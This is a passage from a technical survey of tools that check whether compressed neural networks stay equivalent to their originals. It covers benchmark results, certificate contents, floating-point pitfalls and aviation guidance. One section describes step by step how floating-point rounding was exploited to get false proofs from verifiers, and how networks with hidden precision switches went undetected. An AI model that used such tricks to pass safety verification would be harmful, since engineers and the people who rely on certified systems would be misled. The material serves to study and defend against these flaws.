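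At ε = 0.05, NeuroDiff proved that one of the five scores from a 16-bit copy of an ACAS Xu network matches the original's across the region of Katz and colleagues' property 7. The proof took 23 minutes, two thirds of NeuroDiff's total time at that tolerance. The region covers nearly the whole input domain of the network, so a proof over almost every possible encounter is feasible for one score, at least at ε = 0.05. NeuroDiff ran out of time at ε = 0.01. ReluDiff is also limited to one score, because it checks only that of a chosen target output.

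The digit networks were harder to verify. The table shows how many of 100 images ReluDiff verified for each network when every pixel could change by up to 3 of 255 grey levels, and how many it verified when three random pixels could take any value.

| Hidden layers | All pixels ±3 | Three free pixels |
|---|---|---|
| 3 layers of 100 neurons | 100 | 100 |
| 2 layers of 512 neurons | 100 | 100 |
| 4 layers of 1,024 neurons | 22 | 100 |

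For the largest network, NeuroDiff extended the manageable range of input changes to up to 6 grey levels in every pixel. When 27 pixels could take any value, it proved 83 of 100 claims.

### VeryDiff on pruned networks

Teuber and colleagues compared VeryDiff with four other tools on networks pruned by the developers of VeriPrune, who had removed 5% to 30% of the neurons from ACAS Xu networks and 5% from digit-recognition networks. NNEquiv and MILPEquiv were built to check equivalence. α,β-CROWN and Marabou verify single networks, so they were given the original and pruned networks joined into one. In the 2024 verification competition, α,β-CROWN had been the fastest tool overall and Marabou the fastest that ran only on CPUs. Each tool had two minutes to check each claim, using one thread of a four-core desktop computer.

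| Claims | Tool | Proofs | Counterexamples | VeryDiff's median speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu (306) | VeryDiff | 150 | 153 | |
| ACAS Xu (306) | α,β-CROWN | 121 | 150 | 15× |
| ACAS Xu (306) | Marabou | 110 | 109 | 141× |
| ACAS Xu (306) | NNEquiv | 37 | 142 | 37× |
| ACAS Xu (306) | MILPEquiv | 16 | 3 | 7,225× |
| MNIST (701) | VeryDiff | 352 | 62 | |
| MNIST (701) | α,β-CROWN | 175 | 110 | 517× |
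| MNIST (701) | Marabou | 10 | 24 | 184× |
| MNIST (701) | NNEquiv | 0 | 103 | 13× |

The speedups cover only claims that both tools settled. NNEquiv proved no MNIST claims, so its figure of 13× describes only the search for counterexamples. Teuber and colleagues warn that the figure of 517× may be exaggerated, because they had set α,β-CROWN to spend 80% of its time tightening the bounds of individual neurons. They consider the counts of settled claims accurate. MILPEquiv timed out so often on MNIST that they stopped testing it after 400 claims, of which it had proved 7 and found counterexamples to 28.

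NeuroDiff needed a separate comparison, because its code bounds only one output. Teuber and colleagues gave VeryDiff the same, weaker property to prove.

| Claims about one output | VeryDiff proofs | NeuroDiff proofs | VeryDiff's median speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu (338) | 169 | 121 | 43× |
| MNIST (1,089) | 457 | 410 | 4.5× |

On MNIST, VeryDiff completed 47 more proofs than NeuroDiff, a modest lead. Its advantage was larger in refuting claims, where it found 242 counterexamples to NeuroDiff's 48.

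The results also show that pruning often changes a network's outputs by more than the tolerance. At least half of the 306 ACAS Xu claims were false, even though Teuber and colleagues had already dropped those that failed at the centre of the input region. On MNIST they began with 2,400 claims about three networks and dropped 1,699 for the same reason, including every claim about the two larger networks, which had lost only 5% of their neurons. That left 701 claims when the property covered all ten scores, compared with 1,089 when it covered only one. A tool that bounds a single output can therefore certify a pruned network whose other scores have moved beyond the tolerance.

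Teuber and colleagues also tested pruning as an engineer might apply it. They removed 21% or 51% of the weights from digit networks and retrained them, restoring accuracy to within 0.1 percentage points of the original. At ε = 1, VeryDiff proved 484 of 3,200 claims and refuted 310, but the other 75% were still undecided after two minutes. This result is probably the best available guide to what an engineer can expect on a compressed image network, and it is much less encouraging than the headline comparison.

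### Finding counterexamples

On the 701 MNIST image claims, VeryDiff found 62 counterexamples, fewer than NNEquiv (103) and α,β-CROWN (110). Teuber and colleagues suspect that α,β-CROWN benefits from its adversarial attacks, which VeryDiff does not yet have. These attacks search for a violation by following the slope of the outputs before any proof begins.

An engineer can get around this by running an attack first and starting VeryDiff only if the attack finds nothing. Checking a reported violation matters because in 13 cases Marabou returned a counterexample to a claim that all the other tools had proved. Teuber and colleagues reported these cases to Marabou's developers as a possible bug.

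### Why five inputs are easier than 784

ReluDiff's test with 66,000 boxes shows why splitting the input region suits networks with few inputs. An average box came from about 14 successive splits. Fourteen splits spread evenly over five inputs shrink each input's range to about a seventh of its width. On a digit image, 14 splits would halve the ranges of 14 pixels and leave the other 770 unchanged.

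The running times on the four-layer digit network fit this explanation. ReluDiff's 22 proofs took less than a minute on average, while the other 78 claims were still unfinished after half an hour. If splitting had been making steady progress, some proofs should have taken 10 or 20 minutes, which would have raised the average.

NeuroDiff's results show the same limit. The table adds the intermediate steps to the one-pass bounds given earlier for the four-layer network at ±3 and ±8.

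| Change allowed in every pixel | Upgraded ReluDiff | NeuroDiff |
|---|---|---|
| ±3 | 0.59 | 0.20 |
| ±4 | 1.02 | 0.36 |
| ±5 | 1.60 | 0.56 |
| ±6 | 2.29 | 0.79 |
| ±7 | 3.02 | 1.04 |
| ±8 | 3.80 | 1.30 |

Paulsen and Wang were trying to prove ε = 1. They report that the upgraded ReluDiff began to struggle at ±4 and that NeuroDiff could handle changes up to ±6. The average one-pass bound reaches 1 at almost exactly those points. On images where every pixel varies, the tools evidently prove little beyond what they prove in the first pass.

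Splitting does help when only a few pixels vary. With 15 free pixels, NeuroDiff took 2.4 seconds per claim. With 24, it took about a minute per proof. With 27, it took about four minutes per proof and left 17 claims unfinished. The time rises steeply, but without the sudden limit that appears when all the pixels vary.

VeryDiff provides the clearest evidence that results on ACAS Xu networks don't predict results on image networks well. Teuber and colleagues ran the tool with and without tracking the difference between the two networks being compared.

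| Networks | Proofs with tracking | Proofs without |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, pruned | 150 | 149 |
| MNIST, 5% of neurons pruned | 352 | 23 |
| MNIST, pruned and retrained | 484 | 106 |

On ACAS Xu, splitting could make up for loose bounds, so tracking the difference yielded only one more proof and made the typical claim slightly slower to verify. On MNIST, it raised the number of proofs 15-fold on one set and more than fourfold on the other. Tests on ACAS Xu alone would have suggested that the central idea of differential verification was hardly worth implementing.

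### What else makes a proof hard

**Size of the region.** The bounds loosen more than proportionally as the region grows. In the table of one-pass bounds, doubling the permitted change from 3 to 6 grey levels quadruples NeuroDiff's ε. A larger region increases the output difference itself and, as in Fukuda and colleagues' counts, makes more neurons unstable.

**Depth.** A shallow network can be verified even if it has many inputs. ReluDiff proved all 100 claims about the activity network at ε = 0.25 in a total of 29 seconds, although each of the 561 inputs could vary over 10% of its range. The network has one hidden layer of 500 neurons, so approximation errors have little chance to build up. On networks that classify particle jets or rice grains, Teuber and colleagues found that tracking the difference helped less when the networks had four hidden layers instead of two. They suggest making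 a network wider rather than deeper if someone plans to verify its equivalence later.

Teuber and colleagues tested δ-Top-1 equivalence on rice networks that had lost between 10% and 90% of their neurons. When the absolute differences between the weights added up to less than 20, tracking the difference between the original and compressed networks typically made proofs more than 100 times faster, and sometimes over 1,000 times faster. The speedup was much smaller when the total exceeded 100. These totals depend on the number and scale of the weights, so they can't be used as thresholds for other networks.

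**Tolerance.** For the 16-bit ACAS Xu copies, tightening ε from 0.05 to 0.01 multiplied NeuroDiff's total time by eight and left five claims open.

The published experiments usually vary several of these factors at once. The four-layer digit network, for example, is both deeper and wider than the two that ReluDiff handled easily, so the failures on it can't be attributed to depth alone.

### The largest networks and regions so far

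The largest network in these three sets of experiments is the digit network with four layers of 1,024 neurons and about 4 million weights. NeuroDiff proved claims about its 16-bit copy. VeryDiff's largest network has three layers of 1,024 neurons. The photograph classifier in Li and colleagues' coverage experiment was larger, but only 30 of its inputs varied.

Even the largest certified image regions are tiny. A change of 6 grey levels in either direction covers less than 5% of a pixel's range, so over 784 pixels the region contains less than one part in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ of all possible images. Most of those images are meaningless patterns, so the fraction exaggerates the problem, but the certificate still covers only near-copies of one test image.

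There is little evidence on other types of network. ReluDiff, NeuroDiff and VeryDiff have reported results only for fully connected ReLU networks, and Paulsen and Wang left convolutional layers, the standard building block of image networks, to future work. EQEV and CoMPAQt have compared convolutional networks, but only small ones. There seems to be no proof of ε-equivalence for a compressed transformer, the architecture behind language models.

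Benchmarks for verifying single networks cover a wider range of models. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists benchmarks with small vision transformers of about 70,000 parameters and a convolutional network of 138 million. A benchmark's inclusion does not mean that the tools can solve it, but researchers on equivalence have not yet had shared problems of this kind to attempt.

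QEBVerif's experiments on integer arithmetic covered digit-recognition networks as large as four layers of 1,024 neurons, but VeryDiff's evaluation excludes quantized networks. Teuber and colleagues explain that no rigorous argument shows that the available equivalence tools, including their own, handle floating-point rounding soundly.

### Shared benchmarks for two networks

Researchers who run rival tools themselves may choose settings that happen to favour their own tool. For example, the single-threaded runs of α,β-CROWN may understate how well it performs on a graphics processor, as in the particle-jet experiment.

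The annual VNN-COMP competition reduces this problem by running every tool on machines of equal cost, with settings supplied by each tool's developers. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report eight teams and 25 benchmarks. But the competition's format for stating claims, VNN-LIB, could then describe only one network with one input and one output, so anyone who wanted to compare two networks had to merge them into a single file. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026), in *VNN-LIB 2.0*, object that the solver can't share bounds between the two halves of the merged file, and that this file is not the one that runs on the device.

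Version 2.0 of the format, released in 2026, lets a query name several networks. To check ε-equivalence, a user writes a query that declares f and f′, gives both the same input, and specifies that some output differs by more than ε. If the solver shows that no input meets these conditions, ε-equivalence is proved. The user can also declare one network "isomorphic to" the other, meaning they have the same structure but different weights. Roy and colleagues intend this for retraining and quantization, and expect solvers to work much faster when they can transfer bounds from one network to the other.

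The new format does not allow arithmetic between different number types, so a query cannot subtract an 8-bit integer output from a floating-point one. The compressed network's file has to convert its inputs and outputs to the reference network's type. Alternatively, the author can declare every number as real, but that explicitly permits the solver to ignore rounding, so the query would no longer check the device's exact arithmetic.

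The 2026 competition included the "isomorphic ACAS Xu" benchmark, available only in the new format. It has 50 networks and 50 of the competition's 3,618 claims, with about 100 seconds for each claim. The name and format suggest that it compares pairs of ACAS Xu networks with different weights, which would make it the competition's first shared test of this kind. It belongs to the "extended" track, for benchmarks that fewer than half of the participants had voted to include.

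α,β-CROWN scored 600 points in that track. The best tool on each of the six benchmarks gets 100, so it must have come first, or shared first place, on the isomorphic one. Because the scores are relative, they don't show how many of the 50 claims it settled. PyRAT, a verifier from the French research institute CEA-List, came third in the track. Its developers used zonotopes that capture relations between several networks, an idea close to VeryDiff's.

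None of the 13 tools entered in the competition was a specialised equivalence verifier such as NeuroDiff, VeryDiff or QEBVerif. The claim that specialised verifiers outperform general ones therefore still depends on their developers' own tests, against versions of α,β-CROWN that are now about two years old. The competition's new benchmark uses the same five-input family as the earlier studies, so it has not yet extended the range of problems either. A set of quantized and retrained image networks, with the weights, scales and tolerances fixed in advance, would be a more informative test.

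## Checking a certificate before relying on it

"Equivalent at ε = 0.05" means little unless the engineer knows which files, inputs and arithmetic the proof covers. Even a complete certificate can be false if the verifier has a bug or the device computes differently from what the proof assumes.

### What a certificate must state

The table shows a complete certificate for one quantized ACAS Xu network. The files, the tool and all the figures are invented.

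| Entry | Example (invented) |
|---|---|
| Reference network | acas_1_1.nnet, hash 7c1e…; previous advisory "clear of conflict", 0 seconds to loss of vertical separation |
| Compressed network | acas_1_1_int8.bin, hash e05b… |
| Input region | Distance 2,000 to 2,500 ft; angle to intruder −0.05 to 0.05 rad; intruder's relative heading 3.10 to 3.14 rad; both speeds 900 to 1,000 ft/s; all real values in the box |
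| Property | ε-equivalence at ε = 0.05 for each of the five scores |
| Result | Proved, with an upper bound of 0.043; largest difference in 1 million random tests 0.031 |
| Arithmetic of f | Real numbers, with the weights exactly as stored |
| Arithmetic of f′ | 8-bit weights and activations, 32-bit sums, ties round up, scales as stored; the bound includes input rounding |
| Tool | ExampleVerify 2.3, settings file attached; rounds lower bounds down and upper bounds up |
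| Record for rechecking | The 1,940 boxes into which the tool split the region |

A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a file's contents. Changing any byte almost certainly changes the hash, so the engineer can detect whether somebody retrained the network or exported it again after the proof.

Physical units let us compare the region with the system's full ranges. Bak and Tran give these as 0 to 60,760 feet for distance, 100 to 1,200 feet per second for the aircraft's own speed, 0 to 1,200 feet per second for the intruder's, and a full circle for both angles. The example's box covers about six billionths of that space by volume. The example also concerns only one of the 45 networks.

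A certificate with coverage γ must also include the input distribution and where exceptions can lie, because they tend to cluster. If the certificate is based on sampling, it also needs the number of inputs tested, the number of violations found, the sampling confidence 1 − α, and the rule for stopping the test.

Some checks take minutes. The engineer can recompute both hashes and run both networks on the box's 32 corners and some random inputs. A difference of 0.045 would be within the tolerance but would still show that the certificate is wrong, because the tool reported a proven bound of 0.043. The engineer can also use the tool to try to prove ε = 0.03. Tests already found a difference of 0.031, so the tool is faulty if it reports a proof.

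### How a sound method can yield a false certificate

Verifiers reason about real numbers but usually calculate in floating-point arithmetic, which rounds after every operation. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that these errors can produce false proofs. They attacked MIPVerify, a complete verifier for single networks, in three steps:

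1. They dimmed an image until MIPVerify could only just prove that no small change would alter its class.
2. They used MIPVerify to find the permitted change that came closest to altering the class.
3. They nudged the pixels of that changed image at random, by up to 0.0000002 at a time, until the program running the network misclassified it.

They tried this on 32 digit images and 32 colour photographs, using five standard ways of computing the network's convolutional layers. In 82 of the 320 combinations of image and method, they found a misclassified image that MIPVerify had ruled out. Winograd convolution, a fast method with larger rounding errors, accounted for 32 of these, and the other four methods for between 8 and 18 each.

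The errors were small. In the hardest case that the attack solved, the correct class led by 0.00032 before the nudging began. The example certificate has a reserve of 0.007 between its proved bound and its tolerance, which would absorb an error of that size, but a Top-1 certificate may have no reserve. Jia and Rinard warn that a reserve does not prove a certificate correct, because a network can magnify rounding errors. They built such a network, and it also made CROWN give a wrong result, although that incomplete verifier's looser bounds had protected it from the first attack.

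Software faults can also make a verifier's results wrong. Jia and Rinard cite earlier reports that MIPVerify and Reluplex occasionally gave wrong results, and that MIPVerify returned "not a number" for pruned networks. A script that reports a violation only if the difference exceeds ε would report no violation in that case, because checking whether "not a number" is greater than ε always returns false.

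The third cause lies outside the verifier. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) proves that a verifier can bound the real-valued network correctly and still be wrong about the program on the device. Floating-point sums depend on the order of the operations. In double precision, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ gives 0, because 2⁵³ + 1 needs one more binary digit than the format has, while 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 gives 1. If the device uses the first order and the verifier uses the second, the verifier obtains the interval [1, 1] even with careful rounding, which excludes the device's result of 0. Many processors add in parallel, so the order can change from run to run.

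An attacker can exploit differences in floating-point precision. The sum 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ is 1 in double precision but 0 in single precision, so the output of a neuron that computes it depends on the precision used. Szász and colleagues built networks with hidden switches of this kind, which change the network's behaviour only in a chosen environment, and every verifier they tested failed to detect them. If f and f′ contained the same switch, a verifier could prove a difference of exactly zero, even though the two would behave differently if f ran in double precision and f′ in single.

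Verifying in exact arithmetic doesn't solve this, because the proof would still concern the real-valued model. Integer hardware avoids much of the problem, since integer sums are the same in any order unless they overflow. A proof about the device's exact integer arithmetic therefore describes f′ as it runs. But if the earlier tests of f ran in floating point, f's rounding error must be added to ε before the test results can be applied to f′.

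### Proofs that a second program can check

A counterexample is easy to confirm, but there is no equally simple evidence that a claim is true. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (Elboher, Isac and colleagues, 2025) describes verifiers that record a proof for a separate program, the checker, to examine. One version of the verifier Marabou records a proof tree, whose branches are the cases it considered. The checker has to confirm that the cases cover every possibility and that no violation can occur in any of them.

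The two-input example from the first section shows what a record for one case can look like. Where the first neuron is active in both networks, f′ − f = 0.2x₁ + 0.1x₂. The box guarantees x₁ ≤ 6 and x₂ ≤ 5. Multiplying these inequalities by 0.2 and 0.1 and adding them gives f′ − f ≤ 1.7, so the record for this bound consists of just the multipliers 0.2 and 0.1. Where the first neuron is active only in f′, the difference is 2.1x₁ − 2x₂. Because the neuron is inactive in f, 1.9x₁ − 2.1x₂ ≤ 0. Adding this inequality, with multiplier 1, to the two box inequalities, with the same multipliers as before, also gives f′ − f ≤ 1.7.

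A solver may take a long time to find good multipliers, but checking them takes a few multiplications and additions. The checker can therefore use exact fractions, which would slow the search too much. With this exact check, a bug in the solver can't make a false claim pass, because wrong multipliers don't add up to the required bound.

According to Elboher and colleagues, recording proofs takes a lot of memory, since the number of cases can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. It also slows the verifier, which has to switch off any shortcut that the proof format doesn't support. They suggest searching first without recording, then producing a proof only for the claims that the search confirms.

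A proof-recording verifier for single networks can in principle handle ε-equivalence if the engineer joins f and f′ into one network, but this loses the advantage of differential verification. Marabou proved few of the digit claims in Teuber and colleagues' comparison, even without recording proofs. None of the specialised equivalence tools seems to produce independently checkable proofs. The Isabelle proof by Athavale and colleagues is about the method, so it would not reveal a bug in a program that implements the method.

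Elboher and colleagues propose a checkable proof that a smaller network, in which intervals replace some of the biases, always produces a range of outputs that contains the original network's output. In their example, three hidden neurons together contribute between −0.55 and −0.45 to the output, so the smaller network drops them and adds that interval to the output bias.

Elboher and colleagues aim to verify the original with less computation, and their network with interval biases can't run on a device. But replacing the interval with its midpoint, −0.5, would give an ordinary network within 0.05 of the original on the same region. The proof would then be a checkable certificate for this kind of pruning. They don't discuss this use, and they had not yet implemented their proposal.

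For tools that split the input region into boxes, the list of final boxes is a simpler record. A second program can confirm that the boxes cover the region and recompute the bound on each. If every split makes two halves, 1,940 final boxes come from 3,879 analyses, so the recheck takes about half the work of the original run. The recheck is independent only if different people wrote the two programs.

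### When each output changes the next input

ε-equivalence compares two networks on the same input, but in a control loop they may share only the first one, because slightly different outputs lead to different inputs from then on.

Habeeb, Gupta and Prabhakar (2024), in *Approximate Conformance Checking for Closed-Loop Systems With Neural Network Controllers*, therefore define a property that allows for different inputs. Two networks are (L, ε)-conformant on a region if

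‖f(x₁) − f′(x₂)‖ ≤ L·‖x₁ − x₂‖ + ε for all x₁ and x₂ in the region,

where ‖·‖ is the sum of the absolute values. L limits how much a difference between the inputs can add to the difference between the outputs.

An ordinary certificate supplies part of this. If f's output never changes by more than L times the change in its input, then

‖f(x₁) − f′(x₂)‖ ≤ ‖f(x₁) − f(x₂)‖ + ‖f(x₂) − f′(x₂)‖ ≤ L·‖x₁ − x₂‖ + ε.

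Every ReLU network has such an L, although the smallest valid one may be large and hard to find. The ε here bounds the sum of the output differences, so if each of five scores differs by at most 0.01 between the two networks, ε = 0.05.

Habeeb and colleagues then bound how far the two systems can drift apart. They assume that the controlled system is linear, so its next state is Ax + Bu, where x is the current state, u is the network's output, and A and B are fixed matrices. Let Δₖ be the distance between the two systems' states after k steps. Then

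Δₖ ≤ ‖A‖·Δₖ₋₁ + ‖B‖·(L·Δₖ₋₁ + ε) = h·Δₖ₋₁ + ‖B‖·ε, with h = ‖A‖ + ‖B‖·L,

where ‖A‖ is the most by which A can stretch a difference. Starting from Δ₀ = 0 and applying this repeatedly gives

Δₖ ≤ ‖B‖·ε·(1 + h + h² + … + hᵏ⁻¹).

If h is below 1, the bound never exceeds ‖B‖·ε/(1 − h), however long the system runs, but if h is above 1, the bound grows exponentially as the system runs.

Their main example is a rocket that lands automatically, starting at position 60 with velocity 40. They compare it with a modified system in which differences shrink on their own. The table uses their formula with L = 1 and ε = 2.

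| Steps | Rocket (h = 1.101) | Modified system (h = 0.901) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 1.3 |
| 50 | 241 | 2.0 |
| 100 | about 29,900 | 2.0 |

A safety proof carries over for k steps if the system with f stays further from every unsafe state than the bound on Δₖ. If the rocket always stayed at least 5 units from every unsafe state, the proof would carry over for the first 13 steps. The simulated systems always drifted apart by less than the bound, and Habeeb and colleagues acknowledge a large gap between the bound and the simulated drift when h is above 1.

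One way to check conformance is to join both networks into one that takes x₁ and x₂ as separate inputs, then run an existing verifier on it. This took less than a second for each of eight pairs of small collision-avoidance networks with three inputs. Joining two ACAS Xu networks would give ten inputs instead of five, which makes splitting the input space much harder.

This approach has a serious limitation for ACAS Xu, because the aircraft follows an advisory, not a score. Two almost identical inputs on either side of a decision boundary can produce "clear of conflict" and a strong turn of 3 degrees per second. If ε is measured in turn rate, it must then be at least 3 degrees per second, even if f′ is an exact copy of f. A small ε for the scores therefore gives no useful bound on the flight path.

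Bak and Tran's method avoids the problem by analysing the whole loop. It rounds the positions, speeds and headings to a grid before they reach the network. It then works backwards from every possible collision, one second at a time, to see whether a normal encounter could have led there. The method only needs to run the network on grid points, so it would work just as well on a compressed network.

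It also suggests a simple equivalence test for systems that round their inputs this way. If f and f′ choose the same advisory at every grid point for each of the 45 networks, the two closed loops behave identically. The amount of computation depends on how fine the grid is.

When a proof is not feasible, an engineer can compare the control loops statistically. *Probabilistic Conformance for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) compares how long a system takes to settle under a reference controller and under neural controllers of several sizes. The mismatch statistic was 0.98 with 30 neurons per layer and between 0.31 and 0.35 with 45, 60 or 300. Such a test measures only one aspect of behaviour, and two loops that settle equally fast can still follow different paths.

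### What aviation guidance asks for

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) treats the trained network and the network that runs on the aircraft as separate things to verify. A study that EASA hosts describes a W-shaped development process in which engineers train the model, verify the learning process, implement the model, and then verify the "inference model", the version that runs on the target hardware. Quantization and pruning for that hardware fit naturally into the implementation step, so checks made before that step don't replace checks made after it.

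EASA's detailed guidance is Issue 02 of its concept paper, which covers machine learning that assists people (Level 1) or works jointly with them (Level 2). EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness* terms of reference make this paper the basis for new rules. EASA published the first proposal, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025, according to Czech CAA's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025). Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) describes the proposal as a generic framework and reports that EASA planned a second one for 2026 to apply it to particular areas of aviation.

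The industry standard is a joint project of SAE International in the United States, which calls it ARP6983, and EUROCAE in Europe, which calls it ED-324. According to their presentation for the US Federal Aviation Administration, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the first issue covers only supervised learning in networks that no longer change once in use. The ACAS Xu networks meet that condition. The standard also goes no higher than assurance level C, on a scale where A is the strictest. A collision-avoidance system whose failure would be serious enough to require level A or B would be outside its scope, even with a certificate of equivalence.

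The standard was still a draft in August 2025. A first ballot had produced about 1,800 comments, and the committee planned a second ballot for March 2026 and publication in June 2026. Publication had apparently not been announced by early October 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114*, a list of the committee's documents, gives June 2027 as the target for the standard's supporting information.

Neither the W-shaped process nor the committee's presentation mentions formal equivalence, either as a requirement or an accepted method. When verifying the inference model, an applicant could offer a certificate as evidence alongside tests on the target hardware, but would have to agree with the authority in advance on how much the certificate counts.
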